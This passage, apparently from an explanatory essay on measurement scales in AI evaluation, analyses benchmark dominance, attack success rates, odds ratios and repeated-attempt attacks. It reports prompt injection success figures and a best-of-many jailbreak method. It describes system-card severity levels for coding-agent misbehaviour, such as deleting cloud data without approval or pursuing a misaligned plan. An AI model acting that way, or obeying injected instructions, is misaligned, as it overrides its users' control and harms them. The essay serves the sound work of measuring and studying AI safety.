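where *β* is positive and *h* is any function that increases with speed. Since *β* and *h* can vary separately, one classifier dominates another exactly when its mean accuracy is at least as high and its speed ratings are at least as good at every threshold. With accuracy alone, GSD just compares means. With ordinal metrics alone, it is ordinary stochastic dominance. In practice, researchers apply the rules only to combinations that occur in their data, which permits more utility functions and so settles fewer pairs.

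In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) define the *GSD-front* as the set of classifiers that no other classifier strictly dominates. They compared seven classifiers on 80 OpenML datasets, using accuracy, training time and test time. They treated the times as ordinal categories because running times depend heavily on the computer.

Three classifiers were on the front: random forests, single decision trees and nearest neighbours. The Pareto front, which excludes a classifier only if a rival beats it on every dataset, included all seven. Testing for first-order stochastic dominance, which ignores the sizes of accuracy differences, showed no significant differences between the classifiers.

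Surprisingly, single decision trees dominated XGBoost, a method that combines many trees. Some of the permitted utilities depend almost entirely on accuracy, so the trees must have been at least as accurate on average. Jansen and colleagues confirmed this in the OpenML results. But OpenML users choose the settings for the results they upload, so the finding might not hold for well-tuned versions of the methods.

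To test whether a classifier belongs on the front, Jansen and colleagues take each rival in turn and try to reject the hypothesis that it dominates the classifier. They calculate the rival's smallest advantage under any permitted utility, then compare it with the values they get after repeatedly shuffling the results between the two classifiers. For support vector machines, an older type of classifier, they could reject dominance by four of the six rivals. This conclusion would hold even if 7 of the 80 datasets came from an arbitrary other source. The tests show that none of the four rivals is better under all permitted utilities, but not that support vector machines are better than any of them.

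Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the language model Qwen 2.5-7B in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*. For each of 50 openings from Wikipedia and news articles, they compared the human continuation with five machine continuations, each produced by a different method of choosing the next word. Two of the researchers rated every text from 1 to 5 without knowing its source, and the team treated these ratings as ordinal. The only cardinal metric was an automatic score called Q\*Text.

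Human text had the highest average on all three metrics (47.95 on Q\*Text, for example, against 38.66 for the best machine method). The test rejected dominance by each of the five machine methods, so human text belonged on the front, but that result would hold only if no more than one prompt in 50 were contaminated.

Garces Arias and colleagues present GSD as a way to avoid arbitrary weights, but Q\*Text is itself a weighted combination of three measures: how predictable, coherent and varied the text is. GSD doesn't test those weights, and treating differences in Q\*Text as meaningful assumes that the weights are right.

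### The share of weightings that preserve an order

Dominance requires a model to win under all weightings, even absurd ones. When neither model dominates, one might still win under nearly all weightings, so it helps to measure how robust the order is.

One measure is the share of all possible weightings under which a model wins. For two models and three benchmarks, we can draw the weightings as points in a triangle and measure the area where each model leads. If all weightings are equally likely, model A beats B in 83% of them, A beats D in 62%, and D beats C in 91%. B beats D in 54%, although D is slightly ahead when the weights are equal.

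These percentages are meaningful only if the benchmarks share a common unit. If the third benchmark were scored out of 1,000 instead of 100, B's lead over A there would be 50 points instead of 5, and A would win under only 24% of weightings instead of 83%. When the benchmarks have independent scales, only percentages of 0% and 100% are meaningful, and these occur when one model Pareto-dominates the other.

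It is usually better to state which weightings are reasonable and check whether one model wins under all of them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) uses the term *weight family* for such a set, the weightings that users of a benchmark may request. Suppose a point on any of our three benchmarks is worth at most twice as much as a point on any other. A then beats B under every permitted weighting, since even the least favourable one gives A a lead of 10 + 5 − 2 × 5 = 5. D also always beats C. Together with the two cases of Pareto dominance, this fixes the order of four pairs, while the order of A and D and of B and D depends on the weighting.

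Comparing two scoring rules is a weaker check because it covers only one alternative. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) ranks 4,272 language models both by average score and by a statistical model. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.958 and share 19 of their top 20 models. The overlap is reassuring for someone who wants a shortlist, but it doesn't show that the order within the top 20 is stable.

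### How far a scale must bend

On a shared scale, we can calculate how uneven the steps must be to reverse a result. B overtakes A only if the step from 40 to 45 is worth more than the steps from 55 to 60 and from 70 to 80 combined. The first step spans 5 points and the other two span 15, so a point in the first would have to be worth more than three times a point in the others. D's lead over B is much easier to reverse, since it disappears if a point between 38 and 45 is worth more than 1.14 times a point between 70 and 78. Taking logarithms, as in Robertson's test, reverses the order of B and D but not of A and B.

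Economists have argued about how much a test's scale may be transformed. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied whether the gap in average reading scores between Black and white American children grows in the first years of school. On one test's published scale, the gap rose from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. They then searched for the increasing transformations that would minimize or maximize this growth.

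| Scale | Gap in kindergarten | Gap in third grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.25 | 0.61 | +0.36 |
| Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.18 |
| Most growth | 0.12 | 0.64 | +0.52 |

The two extreme scales are nearly step functions, so they shrink most differences in score to almost nothing. In a second test, Bond and Lang allowed only smooth curves, but the growth could still be anything from 0.05 to 0.62.

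In their example, 20 Black children and 20 white children take a test of three skills, which children always learn in the same order. In each group, two children have no skills and two have all three. Of the other 16 in each group, 14 Black children and two white children have one skill, and the rest have two. The white children's scores dominate, so no increasing transformation puts the Black children ahead. But the size of the gap can be anything from 0 to 1.20 standard deviations, depending on how much each skill counts.

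Economists have proposed several remedies. Bond and Lang looked for the scale on which early scores best predict later ones. On that scale, the gap for the test in the table shrank by about 0.05. *Test Score Measurement and the Black-White Test Score Gap* (Penney, 2017) proposes a normalisation that gives the same result after any increasing transformation and has interval properties under "fairly weak assumptions". Eric Nielsen calculated how wrong an estimate could be if the true scale lay within a given distance of the published one, and found that gaps measured at a single time were quite robust.

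### Happiness scales and the replies

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, extended the criticism to surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and then estimate which group has the higher mean. Bond and Lang point out that some increasing transformation reverses the order of the means unless the two curves have exactly the same variance.

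To see why, suppose that group 1 has the higher mean (*μ*₁ > *μ*₂) and group 2 the larger variance (*σ*₂² > *σ*₁²). Replace each happiness level *h* by exp(*ch*), with *c* > 0. The mean of a group becomes exp(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2), so group 2 overtakes group 1 when

*c* > 2(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)/(*σ*₂² − *σ*₁²).

If group 1 has the larger variance, −exp(−*ch*) reverses the result in the same way. Bond and Lang used transformations they consider plausible to reverse standard results in nine areas of happiness research.

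How plausible these transformations are depends on *c*. If the means differ by 0.2 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.1, *c* must be above 1.9. Each standard deviation of happiness would then be worth about 6.7 times the one below it, which is a very strong claim about happiness.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that renumbering the answers can reverse a result only if an effect is positive in some parts of the distribution and negative in others, so that stochastic dominance fails. They also argue that most reversals require people to use the answer scale in a strongly non-linear way, which people probably don't do.

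One of their examples is the claim that Americans did not become happier as the country grew richer. Between 1973 and 2006, the shares of very happy and not too happy people both tended to fall as income rose. With equally spaced answers, average happiness fell slightly. It rises instead if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the step from there to "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik grant that a ratio like this may seem plausible, but no renumbering makes the rise statistically significant. (The fall wasn't significant with equal spacing either.)

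Kaiser and Lepinteur later measured how people space the answers on a life-satisfaction scale. They asked 1,127 British and American adults to place the scale's numbers along a line so that the distances matched what respondents had in mind when answering. Their measure of unevenness is 0 for equal steps and would be about 0.3 for random placement. The average was 0.174 after they excluded careless answers and corrected for low effort.

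They also derive the least uneven spacing that removes the difference between two groups. For a scale numbered from 1 to *K*, let *dₖ* be the difference between the groups in the share of answers above *k*, let *D* be the difference in means and let *V* be the variance of the *dₖ*. The smallest unevenness that brings the means level is

*C*\* = |*D*| / [(*K* − 1)√((*K* − 2)*V*)],

provided that every step of the resulting scale is still positive.

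This formula works for language-model judges too. In the earlier example, one model earned a grade of 4 on all 100 answers, and another earned 40 grades of 3 and 60 of 5. The second model's mean is 0.2 higher, the *dₖ* are 0, 0, −0.4 and 0.6, and *C*\* is about 0.08. Numbering the grades 1, 2.02, 3.04, 4.22 and 5 produces a tie. People's spacing of grades is typically about twice as uneven as that, so the lead is fragile, but it would reverse only if the step from 3 to 4 were sufficiently larger than the step from 4 to 5.

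The evidence that people space answers fairly evenly doesn't apply to benchmarks, where the spacing depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Benchmark spacing could realistically be very uneven, as with Tests P, Q and R.

### Sampling error is a separate problem

A model that dominates another on observed scores may not dominate it on new questions. Suppose each of the three benchmarks has 300 questions drawn at random from a larger population, and the models' errors are independent. A's mean lead over C is 11.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.4, so A almost certainly has the higher mean in the population. But A's 5-point lead on benchmark 3 has a margin of error of 7.7 points. C could well be better there, in which case A would not dominate it. Dominance is harder to establish than a difference in means because it requires A to lead in the population on every benchmark.

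With 3,000 questions per benchmark, the margin of error on benchmark 3 would shrink to 2.4 points, and A's dominance over C would be fairly secure. The extra questions would also make it more certain that A beats B on two benchmarks and loses on the third, but the overall winner between them would still depend on how much each benchmark counts.

Recent work on language models mostly addresses sampling error. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the prompt with which a model performs best often changes from one evaluation to the next, especially when the tests are small. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses human preferences to rank models on different kinds of prompt, and puts one model above another only where the data support it. But neither a larger test nor a wider margin of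 error would reveal that a ranking depends on the spacing of the scale.

In practice, the two problems often occur together. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that about 95% of results significant at the 0.1% level remained significant at the 5% level under any increasing renumbering of the answers. Results with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 often lost their significance even under plausible renumberings. For survey results like these, a very small *p*-value therefore suggests that the finding will survive renumbering, but dominance still needs to be checked because even a highly significant difference can depend on the spacing.

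## Differences and ratios of safety scores

Dominance can establish that one model is safer than another, but developers and regulators also want to know how much safer. They usually measure this with attack success rates, the share of adversarial attempts that elicit the behaviour being tested for. As records of a test, these rates are proportions on an absolute scale, so both their differences and their ratios are meaningful. But comparing two safeguards by differences can give a different ranking than comparing them by ratios.

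### Four comparisons of two safeguards

Suppose Safeguard A cuts the attack success rate on one system from 40% to 20%, and Safeguard B cuts it on another system from 4% to 1%.

| Comparison of after with before | Safeguard A | Safeguard B | Larger improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in attack success | 20 points | 3 points | A |
| Ratio of attack success | 0.50 | 0.25 | B |
| Ratio of safe responses | 1.33 | 1.03 | A |
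| Odds ratio | 0.375 | 0.242 | B |

The difference is the number of attacks each safeguard stops per 100 attempts, which is 20 for A and 3 for B. The ratio of attack success rates is the fraction of successful attacks that remain for the same number of attempts, which is a half for A and a quarter for B. The ratio of safe response rates measures how much more common safe responses become, which is a third for A and only 3% for B. The system B protects already responded safely 96% of the time, so no safeguard could have made its safe responses more than 4.2% more common.

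The ranking by ratio therefore depends on whether we count failures or safe responses, as it did with accuracy and error rates. The *odds ratio* avoids this. The odds of an attack succeeding are *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the attack success rate. Safeguard A cuts the odds from 2/3 to 1/4, and Safeguard B cuts them from 1/24 to 1/99. If we count safe responses instead, both odds ratios become their reciprocals, 2.67 and 4.13, and B still shows the larger change.

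Odds ratios are harder than differences to convert into numbers of incidents, and a whole test's odds ratio is not generally the average of the odds ratios for its parts. Suppose a safeguard cuts attack success from 50% to 20% on half of a test's prompts and from 20% to 5.9% on the other half. The odds ratio is about 0.25 in each half but 0.28 for the whole test. The drop in attack success for the whole test is about 22 percentage points, which is the average of the 30-point and 14.1-point drops in the two halves.

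None of these figures shows which safeguard is better in general, because each safeguard protected a different system. To predict how B would do on A's system, where attacks succeed 40% of the time without a safeguard, we have to assume that some measure of B's effect stays constant. If the ratio stays constant, B would cut the rate to 10%, and if the odds ratio does, to about 14%. Both are lower than A's 20%. If the difference stays constant, B would cut the rate only to 37%. Testing both safeguards on both systems would show how they actually compare.

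### When a difference measures harm avoided

Differences matter most to someone who wants to reduce total harm. Let *N* be the number of attempts a system faces, *p* the attack success rate and *H* the average harm from a successful attack. The expected harm is *NpH*, and a safeguard that lowers the rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁ reduces it by

*NH*(*p*₀ − *p*₁).

If both systems face 1,000 attempts a month and successful attacks do the same average harm on each, Safeguard A prevents 200 successful attacks and Safeguard B prevents 30. If B's system instead faces 10,000 attempts while A's still faces 1,000, B prevents 300. B prevents more harm than A whenever *NH*, the number of attempts times the average harm per successful attack, is more than 6.67 times as large on B's system as on A's.

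This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the attempts the system will actually face and that the safeguard doesn't change how many attempts people make, though attackers who fail may well try again. Perrier points out that the tools of quantitative risk analysis work only with variables of known scale type. Here, harm must be on a ratio scale, with zero meaning no harm. If we could add a constant *b* to every harm score, we would add *Npb* to the expected harm. That amount differs between systems, so it could change which one looks more dangerous.

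The formula also adds harms. This seems right for a thousand separate frauds, but a single disaster that does the same total damage might be worse, for instance if nobody could recover from it.

### A percentage claim from a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, includes tests of how often the model produces forbidden content in response to difficult prompts. OpenAI built these prompts around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. It warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic, so multiplying the difference between two models' error rates by the number of users does not predict incidents.

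The other test estimates how often a model gives forbidden responses in ordinary traffic. OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol and, for comparison, GPT-5.5 each write the last response again, and labelled the new responses automatically. OpenAI found two significant changes. Forbidden sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and forbidden responses about mental health fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

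The stated rise matches the printed rates. Those rates give a fall of 33%, but rounding can explain why this differs from the stated fall. A rate printed as 0.03% could be anything from 0.025% to 0.035%, so the printed rates are consistent with any fall up to 57%.

The two percentages are about the same size but represent different numbers of responses. In 100,000 responses, we should expect about 20 more violations involving sexual content and 10 fewer involving mental health. We can calculate these numbers because OpenAI reported the rates as well as the percentages. Whether users are better off depends on how harmful each kind of violation is. OpenAI judged the relative increase in sexual content violations to be notable but the absolute rate to be still low.

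Labelling errors can distort either comparison. OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviours. If the labeller misses half of each model's violations, both true rates are twice the measured ones, so the measured percentage change is right but the measured difference is half the true one. If the labeller instead catches every violation but also wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 responses from each model, the true mental-health rates are 20 and 10 per 100,000, not the measured 30 and 20. The difference is still 10 per 100,000, but the true fall is 50%, not 33%.

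The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing several categories. In ten categories with no real change, that threshold could produce about one false positive.

A ratio is less informative without its base rate. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the later model GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean 500 flags compared with 1,000, or 5 compared with 10, and the second difference could easily be due to chance.

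### Repeated attempts

All of these rates describe single attempts, but an attacker who fails can often try again. If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The table applies this to two invented systems, C and D, with attack success rates of 1% and 0.1%.

| Attempts | System C | System D | Difference (points) | Ratio |
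|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 53.9 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 36.8 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.995% | 0.005 | 1.0 |

System D is safer in every row because the formula increases with *p*. But the ratio starts at 10 and falls to 1, while the difference grows and then almost vanishes. The claim that D is ten times as safe therefore holds for a single attempt but not for a thousand.

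The logarithm of the chance that all *k* attempts fail is *k* × log(1 − *p*). Changing *k* multiplies this logarithm by the same constant for both systems, just as changing a unit would, so the ratio between their logarithms is about 10 for any number of attempts. An attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts against D as against C for the same chance of success. An even chance takes 69 attempts against C and 693 against D.

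Repeated attempts can also change how Safeguards A and B compare. With ten independent attempts, A cuts the attacker's chance of success from 99.4% to 89.3%, and B cuts it from 33.5% to 9.6%. B still has the lower ratio, but it now also has the larger difference, 24 percentage points against 10. B's difference first exceeds A's at eight attempts.

The examples so far assume that attacks succeed at the same rate on every prompt. If the rate varies between prompts, even which of two systems ranks as safer can change. Suppose attacks on System E succeed 0.5% of the time on every prompt, while attacks on System F always succeed on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

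| Attempts on each prompt | System E: prompts with at least one success | System F: prompts with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 39% | 1% |

E is safer against a single attempt, and F is safer against three or more. Extra attempts don't help against F, because they succeed only on prompts where the first one did. This comparison assumes that the attacker wants the answer to one particular prompt. An attacker who tried 100 randomly chosen prompts once each, and needed only one to work, would have a 39% chance of success against E and a 63% chance against F.

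The same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever one system's failures are more concentrated than another's. If single attempts have the same average success rate against two systems, repeated attempts help an attacker more against the system whose failures are spread more evenly over the prompts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, report an experiment with two versions of the language model Llama 2. Under most settings, the success rate for one attempt stayed near 20%, but the rate for 49 attempts varied much more because the settings changed how the successes were distributed over the prompts. The average success rate for single attempts is therefore not even an ordinal measure of safety against repeated attempts.

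Applying the formula to an average rate can also greatly overstate the danger. VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. If every attempt had that chance independently, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt and be practically 100% by the 200th. The actual figure at 200 attempts was 78.6%. Almost every attempt must have failed in some cases, or else repeated attempts tended to fail together.

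### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing attack success rates. The first is *conceptual coherence*: the rates must estimate quantities that can be meaningfully compared. For example, it makes little sense to judge a new medical treatment by comparing its patients' two-year survival with the three-year survival of patients on the old one. The second is *measurement validity*: the test must measure those quantities.

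Their example of an incoherent comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one against the same model. The older method got one response per prompt, while the new one got 392, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. If each response had just a 1% chance of success, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent responses succeeded. The reported rates therefore can't show which method is more effective.

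The choice of prompts can make a safety score invalid, because a high success rate reveals little about safety if many of the prompts aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that some asked only for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied with it, seven were borderline and two were acceptable.

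Validity can also fail because of the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether an attack succeeded. Let *t* be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of safe responses that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true rate is *p*, the expected measured rate is

*r* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*t* − *f*)*p*.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can appear to differ. In their example, half of all attacks succeed on both systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of safe responses on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Equal judge accuracy therefore doesn't make the measured rates comparable, because the judge can undercount successful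 attacks on one system and overcount them on the other.

Changing the judge can reverse which of two models scores higher. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests of two Claude models, Haiku and 3.5 Sonnet. With a rule-based judge, the success rate across prompts was 24% for Haiku and 40% for 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for 3.5 Sonnet.

If a judge has the same error rates on all systems, we can still draw some conclusions from its scores without knowing those rates. The formula shows that, as long as *t* is greater than *f*, the measured rate is the true rate multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Like temperatures in Celsius, measured rates therefore give the right order and the right ratios of differences, but not the right ratios of rates. In the next table, the judge recognises 92% of successes and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses.

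| | True rates | True ratio | Measured rates | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A | 40% → 20% | 0.50 | 38% → 20% | 0.53 |
| Safeguard B | 4% → 1% | 0.25 | 5.6% → 2.9% | 0.52 |

The judge makes few mistakes, but they almost eliminate Safeguard B's advantage on the ratio. The differences shrink to 18 points for A and 2.7 for B, but A's is still 6.67 times B's. Low rates are distorted most because false alarms make up a larger part of them. An evaluator who estimates *t* and *f* by checking a sample of verdicts by hand can recover the true rate as (*r* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

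Faulty test software can also make a model look safe. Berriche and colleagues found that one cybersecurity benchmark's software cut off every response at the first line break. The model Qwen3.6 put a line break in its reasoning before giving any answer, so its answers came out empty, and fixing the fault raised its score by 85.9 points. An empty answer counts as a mistake on a knowledge test, but a safety test could easily count it as a refusal, in which case the same fault would lower the attack success rate.

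### Severity levels and letter grades

Attack success rates count all successes equally, however harmful they are. To distinguish between them, evaluators often use severity levels. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without approval. Level 4 applies only when the action is part of a broader misaligned plan.

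Severity levels are ordinal, so an average severity depends on how we number them. Suppose one model causes 100 incidents at level 1 and another causes 20 at level 3 on the same tasks. The totals are 100 and 60 if we add up the level numbers, but 100 and 200 if a level 3 incident is ten times as harmful as one at level 1. To compare expected harm, someone has to judge how many minor incidents are as bad as one serious incident. Without that judgement, evaluators can still check for dominance by counting the incidents at or above each level.

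OpenAI focused on level 3 incidents instead of averaging its levels. It found these incidents more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. It warned that the levels were not directly comparable with those in earlier system cards. If the definition of level 3 changes between reports, a rise in level 3 incidents doesn't necessarily mean worse behaviour.

Letter grades are also ordinal. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded the safety practices of nine AI companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, converted the letters to American grade points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the results across domains. The table lists each company's published domain grades from highest to lowest.

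| Company | Domain grades, sorted | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+, B, B−, B−, C+, D+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B−, C+, C+, C, C, D+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | B−, C+, C, C, C−, D | 2.01 |
| Meta | C−, D+, D+, D+, D−, F | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | C−, D, D−, F, F, F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C−, D, D−, D−, F, F | 0.87 |
| xAI | D, D, D−, F, F, F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D−, D−, F, F, F, F | 0.47 |
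| Mistral | D−, F, F, F, F, F | 0.33 |

If a given letter means the same in every domain and the domains count equally, these grades put all nine companies in a single order, whatever numbers replace the letters, as long as higher grades get higher numbers. When each company's grades are sorted from highest to lowest, each grade is at least as high as the corresponding grade of the company with the next-lower overall score. The one exception is Z.ai, whose overall score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud's even though Alibaba Cloud matches or beats it in every domain.

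Rounding probably explains this. For all nine companies, the average of the published letter grades is lower than the overall score, which suggests that the institute rounded domain averages down to the nearest letter. On the usual American scale a D− is worth 0.7, so an F could represent any average from 0 to just below 0.7. Z.ai's three Fs may therefore represent higher averages than Alibaba Cloud's two. Rounding also affects the overall grades. OpenAI's 2.28 appears as a C in the institute's table, which is the result of rounding down, and as a C+ in its text, which is the result of rounding to the nearest letter, since a C+ is worth 2.3.

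The sizes of the gaps between scores are much less reliable than the order of the scores. Anthropic's score is twice Meta's, but it would be only 1.58 times Meta's if every grade were worth one more point, with an F worth 1 instead of 0. The steps between grades are also uneven, with 0.7 points between F and D− and 0.3 or 0.4 between every other adjacent pair.

When experts disagree, uneven steps between grades can change which company ranks higher. Suppose two experts give one company a B+ and an F, and give another company two C−s. In grade points, the first company averages 1.65 and the second 1.70. If all the steps were equal, with F as 0 and A+ as 12, the averages would be 4.5 and 4, and the first company would be ahead. Outsiders can't check how often such reversals happened in the index, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

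### Offsetting one hazard against another

Meta scores well above Alibaba Cloud overall, but it gets a D− for current harms, where Alibaba Cloud gets a C−. Averaging allows Meta's higher grades in other domains to offset its D−. Whether they should depends on values as well as on the measurement scales.

High scores can offset a failing score and hide it completely in an average. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index that rates models based partly on European law. Its overall grade is an equally weighted average, with scores of 65 to 79 labeled "Good" and scores below 50 labeled "Poor".

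| Model | Separate scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49, 93, 68 | 70 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51, 87, 62 | 67 | 51 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 48, 87, 64 | 66 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 50, 78, 67 | 65 | 50 |
| Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | 50, 68, 63 | 60 | 50 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest average of these five models and earns a "Good", although one of its scores is "Poor". If we rank the models by their lowest scores instead, it falls to fourth. But the models' lowest scores are all within three points of each other, so that ranking could easily be due to chance.

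Offsetting makes sense when someone can express all the hazards in one unit and cares only about the total. A bank might accept slightly more of one kind of fraud in return for much less of another, because it can count both in dollars. The exchange rate between hazards works like the weights on benchmarks and needs the same kind of justification.

Averaging safety scores across hazards is harder to defend when different people bear the harms. In its report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic announced the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection. It also described problems in some areas of child safety, which it had largely fixed by changing the instructions given to the model on its website. An average could have let the first result offset these problems, but better resistance to prompt injection does not help a child whom the model fails to protect. Averaging is also harder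 to defend when attackers can choose which hazard to exploit, because strong protection against the others may only direct them to the one with the weakest protection.

Ranking models by their lowest score prevents a high score on one hazard from offsetting a low score on another, but it gives too little weight to scores above the lowest. A model that scores 70 on each of three hazards would rank above one that scores 99, 99 and 69. Comparing minimum scores also requires all the hazards to be scored on the same scale.

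Setting a separate threshold for each hazard doesn't require a shared scale, because when an evaluator renumbers a hazard's scores, the threshold is converted along with them. However, this method doesn't rank the models that pass, and someone must justify each threshold. Chance also matters more as hazards are added. A model with a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only about a 60% chance of passing them all.

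OpenAI uses thresholds of this kind for dangerous capabilities. It treated the GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. When GPT-6 Astra reached the higher "Critical" level in cybersecurity, OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. With a separate threshold for each hazard, a low level on one can't offset a high level on another, as it could in an average.

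An evaluator can combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum score on every hazard and ranking the models that meet it by their average scores. In the example of 99, 99 and 69, both models would meet a minimum of 60, and the stronger one would rank first by average.

The same reasoning applies across models when an attacker can choose which one to use. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares safeguards by how many dollars an attacker would need to break them reliably. Dollars are on a ratio scale that all models share, so the lowest cost is meaningful. In tests of four models, defeating the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held. An average cost would be misleading even if the testers knew the cost of breaking the other two, because an attacker needs to pay only for the cheapest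 attack. Making the strongest model harder to break would raise the average but leave the lowest cost unchanged. FAR.AI therefore published a minimum standard alongside the ranking, built from defences that some developers already use.

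## Capability scales built from statistical models

Security testers can use dollars as a unit for every model, but ability has no unit, so some researchers try to build one. They assume that each model has a *latent trait*, an unobserved quantity such as ability, and that a curve called the *link function* relates this trait to the model's expected score. They then look for the trait values that best reproduce the observed scores. This can produce an interval scale, but how much its intervals can be trusted depends on how well the assumptions hold.

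### Bradley–Terry strengths and Elo ratings

The simplest case is a contest with a winner and a loser, such as a chess game or a vote between two chatbots' answers. The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each player *i* a positive strength *aᵢ* and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability

*aᵢ*/(*aᵢ* + *aⱼ*).

The ratio of two players' strengths is then the odds that the first beats the second, as Turner explains in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019). A player three times as strong as an opponent wins three games out of four on average.

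The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, which implies that the relative chances of choosing two options don't depend on what else is on offer. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) shows that the resulting strengths are unique up to multiplication by a constant. They therefore lie on a ratio scale, and *Multi-Opponent James Functions* (2015) reports that Luce described them that way. Lewis points out that the scale has a true zero, since a player of zero strength would lose to everyone, and that doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent.

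*Elo ratings*, used in chess, put these strengths on a logarithmic scale as 400 × log₁₀(*a*) plus a constant. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. Only differences affect the predictions, so the logarithms are fixed only up to an added constant, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes. The factor of 400 is also a convention. Ratings therefore lie on an interval scale, so it is meaningful to say that one lead is twice another, but not that one rating is twice another.

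Some games provide a natural reference point. For small Hex boards, where a program can play perfectly, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets the rating of perfect play to zero. It then makes sense to say that one player is twice as far from perfect play as another, measured in log-odds.

These scale types hold only if a single strength per player explains who beats whom. This can be tested, because under the model odds must multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time.

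Cycles break this rule. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. All three get the same rating, which predicts a 50% win rate in every pairing. Now someone enters an identical copy of C, and everyone plays everyone else equally often. In each round of six games, the expected wins are 1.75 for B, 1.5 each for C and its copy, and 1.25 for A. With this schedule, Bradley–Terry ranks players by total wins, so B comes first and A last, although A still beats B 75% of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that developers can use copies to manipulate Elo ratings, much as they can the Borda count.

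The rule can also fail without any cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo is inaccurate for some simple games in which stronger players always have the advantage. For example, if A beats B and B beats C 90% of the time each, then under Elo A should beat C 98.8% of the time. But if luck gives even the worst player a 5% chance of winning, A can't win more than 95% of the time.

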